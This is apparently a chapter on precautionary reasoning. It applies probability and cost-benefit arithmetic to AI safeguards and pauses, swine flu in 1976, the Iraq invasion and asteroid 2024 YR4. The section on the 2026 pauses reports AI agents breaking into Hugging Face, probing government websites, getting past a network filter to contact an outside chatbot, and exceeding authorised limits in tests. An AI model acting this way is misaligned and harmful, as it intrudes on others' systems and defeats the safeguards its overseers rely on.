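The trial's results do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions in 2025. Suppose one of them had put the probability that the dangerous ability was present at 5 per cent, had set its threshold for taking precautions at 1 per cent, and then judged the results twice as likely if the ability was absent as if it was present. Its odds would fall from 5 : 95 to 2.5 : 95, a probability of 2.6 per cent, which is still high enough to justify the safeguards. Even if later research showed conclusively that the ability was absent, the false alarm would not have been a mistake, because the companies had to decide on what they knew in 2025.

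### A mathematician's reasons

Individuals face the same choice with much less information. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He asked Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed although he was not an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he should be, and because so much was at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

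This working hypothesis commits Gowers only to accepting that the danger is worth investigating. He could do that at a very low credence, because if he is wrong he loses only some of his time. He also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but the reduction is an assumption, and Tsimerman himself thinks that an international treaty would do far more for safety than better mathematics. However, the case for joining a panel doesn't need such a large effect, since a reduction of one in a billion would still save eight lives on average.

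Gowers had avoided looking into the matter before, partly because he feared what he might find. If he came to think there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, could he face his one-year-old grandson without making a great effort to prevent it? He compares this with his refusal, years earlier, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Clifford's shipowner likewise avoided a question because the answer might be expensive. Gowers felt he could not look into the danger without taking on its obligations. This is a further reason to keep acceptance and belief apart, since people will find it easier to examine an unwelcome hypothesis if doing so commits them to nothing beyond the next step.

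Gowers also says that his earlier doubts were mostly the first objections that occur to anyone, such as that an AI can't want to kill us unless it has wants. He had not known the standard replies, or the replies to those replies. A sceptic with reasons like these has little basis for a credence below 1 per cent, even if she turns out to be right.

### How a hypothesis hardens into belief

Pascal expected people who act as if a claim is true to end up believing it, and he wanted this to happen. The same effect is a danger when people take precautions against an unlikely threat. Those who spend years preparing for a catastrophe read mostly about it and work mostly with others who fear it, so they may come to feel that it is likely without any new evidence. A company that hires a team to guard against a threat also gives that team a reason to keep concluding that the threat is real.

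Repetition has a similar effect, because claims lose their qualifications as people pass them on. A company announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a newspaper reports that the model may have it, and a year later somebody cites the model as an example of a system that has it. Reassuring claims change in the same way. "We found no significant difference" in a trial of 153 people can become "AI does not help beginners", and a developer may then rely on that as confidently as the shipowner relied on his ship's earlier voyages.

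A successful precaution also removes some of the evidence that could show whether it was needed. If a company blocks dangerous requests and no attack follows, the filters may have worked, or there may have been nobody to stop. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence both for supporters' claim that the precaution worked and for opponents' claim that the threat was imaginary.

The best protection is to write down at the start how probable the threat seems, what the precaution is for, and which results would end it. People can then compare their later opinion with the earlier one and ask what evidence explains the change. It also helps if the people who test the hypothesis don't stand to lose their jobs or their product depending on the result.

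### What should end a precaution

A precaution is no longer justified once the probability of the threat falls below the threshold for acting on it. That may happen long before anyone proves the threat unreal, so supporters of the precaution should not demand proof of safety before giving it up.

Some evidence lowers the probability much more than other evidence. Take again a company that starts at 5 per cent and has a threshold of 1 per cent. Suppose misuse of a dangerous model would lead to an attack in only one year out of a hundred. A year without an attack then lowers the company's figure from 5 per cent to about 4.95, even with no safeguards to explain the quiet. Suppose instead that the company has a test that reveals the ability of nine out of ten dangerous models, and that nine out of ten harmless models look harmless on it. A harmless-looking result is nine times as likely from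 a harmless model, so it lowers the figure to about 0.6 per cent, and the company can remove the safeguards. If missing a dangerous model did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be about 0.1 per cent and the company would need a second, independent test.

In 1942, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire recommends the same approach for AI and says that the physicists investigated the hypothesis "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". The physicists had the advantage that the atmosphere did not change while they worked. By the time a company finishes testing one AI model, it usually has a more capable one almost ready, and finding no danger in the first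 is weak evidence that the second is safe.

A company can therefore end a precaution for one model while the reason for having such precautions continues. The danger is that it will apply the safeguards or leave them off out of habit, without asking whether each model needs them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now commits to keeping at least Level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The protections were provisional for Opus 4 and are now a standing rule. That may be sensible, since the company has already built the filters and each new model is more likely than the last to need them. But a standing rule needs a review date even more than a provisional one does, because people who join the company later will not remember that the need for the safeguards was once in doubt.

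## What precautions cost when the threat is not real

Pascal wrote that someone who wagers on God and is wrong loses nothing. His imagined opponent doubted this, and precautions against technology raise the same doubt. The probability at which someone should act on a threat depends on the loss from a false alarm. If that loss were nothing, any probability would be high enough. Three false alarms show how widely the loss can vary.

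| | Probability given at the time | Action | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | "Unknown" officially, 2 to 20 per cent privately | Vaccination of over 40 million Americans | $135 million and about 400 cases of a paralysing illness | No pandemic |
| Iraq, 2003 | None published, but 1 per cent was enough under the "one percent doctrine" | Invasion | $815 billion and over 100,000 deaths | No stockpiles of banned weapons |
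| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | 3.1 per cent at its peak | More observation | Telescope time | No impact |

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In February 1976 a new strain of influenza appeared at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One soldier died, 13 fell ill and perhaps 500 caught the virus (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978, *The Swine Flu Affair*). The strain was related to the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans. On 10 March a committee of experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. President Gerald Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. He announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

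The injections began on 1 October. Officials stopped them on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* reports 532 cases among recently vaccinated people. Some of these would have occurred anyway, and the paper estimates that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. By that estimate, it caused about 400 cases among the 40 million people vaccinated, and the pandemic it was meant to protect them from never came.

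One of the experts, Reuel Stallones, later explained the committee's reasoning with a table of four cells, which Neustadt and Fineberg describe in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | Public health protected | Public health protected |
| Do not vaccinate | Avoidable harm | Public health protected |

This is Pascal's argument from superdominance, and it fails because the top right cell leaves out the stake, as Pascal's opponent objected. Nobody would need a probability if vaccinating were never worse and possibly much better, but it can be worse. Besides the money and the 400 cases, the stake included the CDC's reputation and its work on other diseases, which staff expected the programme to interrupt. Three decades later, *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, recalled that the credibility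 of public health had suffered.

The programme was still defensible given what people knew in March. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 50,000 Americans without the vaccine and 40,000 with it. The programme would then save 200 lives on average. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, put its direct cost at under $500 million in 2006 dollars, which is less than $2.5 million per life saved. That is well below the lowest value American transport officials place on a life. David Sencer had directed the CDC and Donald Millar had helped him run the programme, so they are not neutral, but this calculation supports their view that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake.

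By October, however, the evidence had changed. Health officials had watched for swine flu around the world, particularly in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, but had received only scattered reports of cases among farmers in the American Midwest. If the chance of a pandemic had by then fallen to 0.2 per cent, the programme would save 20 lives on average. If one in twenty of the people with Guillain-Barré syndrome died, the vaccine would kill about as many. Nobody yet knew of that side effect, but if somebody had written down a probability in March, anyone could have seen that the expected benefit had shrunk. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out, Ford had no reason to reconsider as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown.

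Another member of the committee, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence. He also asked what evidence would make them stop, but the committee did not answer. The committee had to decide at once whether to manufacture the vaccine, because vaccine makers grow the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. The decision to inject people could wait, but Sencer put both decisions in a single proposal. Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated the decisions and started the injections only after some agreed event, such as a second outbreak.

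Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, while influenza takes a few days to make people ill and can cross the country by air. Sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak, but that might have been too late for many people. Waiting would have reduced the vaccine's benefit as well as its cost. The World Health Organization did recommend waiting, which turned out to be right, but it did not have a better forecast. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) attributes the recommendation to the limits of what the organization's member states could do.

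Richard Krause, who headed the federal institute for infectious diseases, supported the swine flu vaccinations. Critics later accused him of reacting too slowly to AIDS. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) concludes that officials may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS. The false alarm was therefore a poor guide to how fast they should react to the next threat.

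### One per cent treated as a certainty

The journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. Vice-President Dick Cheney responded that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that they were, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding what to do, a conclusion Taleb and colleagues later reached about ruin. Suskind argues that this reasoning shaped the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Arnoldussen's *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation* also treats the invasion as precautionary reasoning, citing Condoleezza Rice's warning that the "smoking gun" might turn out to be a mushroom cloud.

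The American government published no probability that Iraq would cause such a disaster. In October 2002 its intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes, but low confidence in their judgements about whether Saddam Hussein would share such weapons with al-Qaeda. The danger to American cities required both the weapons and a decision to use them or give them away, so high confidence about the weapons did not amount to high confidence in the threat. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles.

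The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Iraq War had cost the United States $815 billion by 2014. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died, and the organisation Iraq Body Count recorded over 100,000 violent deaths among Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011.

Suppose there had been a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 500,000 people, and that the war was certain to prevent it. The war would then have saved 5,000 people on average, far fewer than it killed. Someone who treats 1 per cent as a certainty counts all 500,000 and reaches the opposite conclusion. Supporters of the war had other reasons for it, including the cruelty of the regime, so this calculation counts against the doctrine but does not settle the whole case for the invasion. The calculation also favours the doctrine, because it leaves out new dangers that the war created, such as Islamic State, which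 grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq.

United Nations inspections were already providing a way to learn about the weapons without going to war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had made hundreds of visits without finding any stockpiles by the time they left, days before the invasion. More inspections might not have proved that Iraq had no weapons, but they would have lowered the probability that it did, and the government could still have gone to war later.

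### An asteroid at 3 per cent

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that this led the International Asteroid Warning Network to send the United Nations its first formal warning. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* reports that the estimate had reached 3.1 per cent by February. This was about three times the probability in Cheney's doctrine, and the main response was to keep observing the asteroid.

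Further observations soon ruled out a collision between the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Earth in 2032, but for months there was still a 4.3 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon. According to ScienceAlert's *It's Official*, the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice more in February 2026, and NASA now expects it to miss the Moon by 13,200 miles. Farnocchia (2026) says in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the new data rule out a collision with the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

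The estimate rose before it fell because astronomers calculate it from the region of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible collision. At first that region is wide. If the Earth takes up a hundredth of it and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1 per cent. New measurements shrink the region, so while the Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share and the estimate rises. Usually, later measurements shrink the region until it no longer includes the Earth, and the estimate drops to zero.

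Observation was the right response to a 3 per cent risk because it was cheap, it was likely to show whether the asteroid would hit Earth, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. The possible loss was also limited, since an asteroid about 60 metres across could devastate a city but not threaten civilisation. If the probability had kept rising, governments could still have prepared an evacuation or a spacecraft to push the asteroid aside. Waiting carried some risk, because the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025 and astronomers did not then expect to see it again until 2028, only four years before the possible impact.

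### How many false alarms to expect

Defenders of precaution often say that false alarms are rare. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* draws on a collection of 34 case studies, most of them about hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where action came decades after the first warnings and millions of people died because of the delay. The collection also includes an analysis of 88 alleged false alarms, of which researchers accepted only four as genuine false alarms, including swine flu. In many of the rest, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled whether it was.

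This low count is good evidence that industries exaggerate the number of false alarms. It is weaker evidence about AI, because regulators usually restrict a chemical only after studies or victims have pointed to harm. It may also mean that regulators wait too long. But if they acted whenever the probability was above 1 per cent, about 98 out of 100 precautions against threats with a probability of 2 per cent would prove unnecessary. People who recommend acting at such low probabilities should therefore expect nearly all their alarms to be false, and the precautions they recommend must be ones that society can sustain repeatedly.

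### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution, using the development of natural areas as their case. Suppose a government can build a dam in a wild valley now or wait ten years, when it will know more about how much people value the wilderness. If it waits, it can still build the dam, but if it builds now, it cannot get the valley back, however valuable the valley turns out to be. Comparing only today's expected benefits leaves out the value of being able to use the later information. Economists call this option value (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value"), and it exists even for a decision-maker with no special dislike of risk.

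The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose a technology will cause a loss of 1,000 units if a certain threat is real. A permanent ban would prevent this loss but lose 50 units of benefits. A one-year halt would lose 2 units and allow a test that shows for certain whether the threat is real, after which the government could impose the ban or drop it. The table gives the expected loss under each policy.

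| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Permanent ban | Halt and test, then ban only if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2.05 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 7 |

A ban is better than doing nothing only if the probability of the threat is above 5 per cent. The halt is better than doing nothing above about 0.2 per cent, because the government pays for the ban only if it needs one. This advantage depends on the test producing information. If it produces none, the government has spent 2 units and faces the same choice a year later, and the halt has helped only if the threat would otherwise have struck during that year.

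Sunstein applied the idea of option value to catastrophic risks in the 2000s and argued that it is often worth paying to keep options open. He also warned that precautions can be irreversible. Nobody can undo an injection or a war, for example. Repealing a ban on a technology may not reverse its effects, because by then the researchers may have left the field and the companies that could have used their work may have closed. Deaths caused by delaying a medicine are also permanent. Anyone who argues for a precaution on the grounds that a catastrophe would be permanent therefore has to count the precaution's own permanent harms as well.

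How easily a precaution against AI risk can be reversed often depends on its details. A company can keep a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private for another six months of tests and still publish them afterwards, but once it publishes them it cannot recall the copies. A treaty that closed every large AI laboratory indefinitely would be much harder to reverse than such a delay.

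### Precautions against AI, from cheap to expensive

The table below compares four precautions, valuing a statistical life at $13 million and counting only the 340 million Americans now alive. The first cost is the upper limit that Shulman and Thornley gave for their proposed research on AI safety. The other costs are invented. For the pauses, we assume that advanced AI would eventually raise American output by a tenth, or about $3 trillion a year, and that a pause delays this gain for as long as the pause lasts.

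| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of safety research | $10 billion | 1 in 440,000 |
| Ten years of compulsory outside audits | $20 billion | 1 in 220,000 |
| A two-month pause by all developers | $500 billion | 1 in 8,800 |
| A one-year pause by all developers | $3 trillion | 1 in 1,500 |

To be as worthwhile as the research, the year-long pause has to reduce the risk 300 times as much. It is also less useful if the danger isn't real. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably helps anyone who uses them, and buyers can learn from an audit what a system can do. After a pause, people have only what they learned or built during it.

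Cheap precautions can also show whether expensive ones are necessary. An audit can test whether a model is able to carry out a dangerous task, and if it is not, that task is no reason to pause. A government that refuses to pay for audits because the threat is unproven will have less evidence when somebody later proposes a pause. However, a fixed audit fee of $50 million, though trivial for the largest developers, could keep a small competitor out of the market.

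### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The suspension covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI announced the suspension on 18 August, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced similar steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

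OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents in the summer, in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

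Neither company seems to have published what the August pauses cost. Both still released new models soon afterwards. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed all later products by two weeks and cost two weeks' revenue at that rate, the loss was roughly $2.7 billion. It was probably much smaller, since customers could go on using the existing models. Even at $2.7 billion, the pause would break even for the country if it reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 1.6 million.

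The September pause may prove much more expensive, because it has no fixed end and it delayed a product. But we can't learn much from these pauses about the cost of stopping all frontier AI development for a year, because each company stopped only particular kinds of work after finding a particular fault, while its competitors carried on.

### What a year's delay costs in lives

The strongest argument against a long pause is that people will die waiting for what AI could have done for them. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would lead to medicines that prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay costs 6 million lives. A pause that lowers the risk of human extinction by Δ saves Δ × 8 billion lives on average, counting only people now alive. It therefore breaks even when

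Δ = 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |

Lost economic growth adds to the cost. To justify the $3 trillion loss in the earlier table, a year's pause must lower the risk by about another 0.07 percentage points. Added to the middle row above, this brings the required reduction to roughly 0.14 percentage points, or about one thirty-fifth of the risk if the risk is 5 per cent.

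This calculation may overstate the harm from delay. It equates a year's delay in AI with a year's delay in medicine, although clinical trials take years however a drug is discovered. A pause limited to the most capable general models would also leave specialised biology tools in use. The calculation also gives every death equal weight. If a new medicine gives the average patient 10 more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, then counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the medical losses to a quarter of the original figure. Counting future generations lowers it much further. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who values all possible future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

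Other assumptions could make delay look better than it is. Developers might waste the year. Chip makers would keep producing chips, so when training resumed, the next models could be a larger and less predictable step than they would have been without the delay. The calculation also leaves out AI's possible role in preventing other catastrophes, which was the basis of Leben's opposite wager.

People who oppose a pause because they expect it to lead to more deaths are predicting the future, just as its supporters are. Nobody has measured how many deaths advanced AI would prevent, and an estimate of 50 per cent needs evidence as much as an estimate of extinction does.

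### When a rival carries on

A pause by one developer is a much weaker precaution than a pause by all. Suppose two equally advanced companies are developing a dangerous kind of AI. If both continue, the risk of catastrophe is 4 per cent, and if both pause to improve safety, it falls to 2 per cent. If only one pauses, the other reaches the dangerous stage first without the improvements, and the risk is 3.8 per cent.

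Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. If both companies pause, each loses 5 units. If only one pauses, it loses 15 units because customers leave, and its rival gains 10. The table shows each company's total expected loss.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | Risk 2%; A loses 25, B loses 25 | Risk 3.8%; A loses 53, B loses 28 |
| A continues | Risk 3.8%; A loses 28, B loses 53 | Risk 4%; A loses 40, B loses 40 |

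A's pause lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points if B also pauses, but by only 0.2 points if B continues. A should therefore pause if it expects B to pause (a loss of 25 instead of 28) and continue if it expects B to continue (40 instead of 53). Both companies would prefer to pause together, but each needs to be confident that the other will pause.

The problem gets harder if the company that continues alone gains 15 units instead of 10. Its net loss is then 23, less than the 25 it would lose in a joint pause. Each company now does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses, so a promise to pause will not hold unless somebody can enforce it.

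Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 for reasons of this kind. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor and Transformer reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The table partly supports this change, since a company without a lead reduces the risk very little by stopping alone. But a firm promise can affect what competitors expect. If B will pause only when it trusts A to do the same, A makes a joint pause less likely by weakening its promise. A company also has an interest in believing that its rivals would never stop.

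In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they could tell a competitor whether a promised pause was really happening. That may be enough to make both companies stop in the first version of the game, but in the second they would also need a penalty for breaking the agreement.

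Not all the companies think they need to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump, who had said days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.
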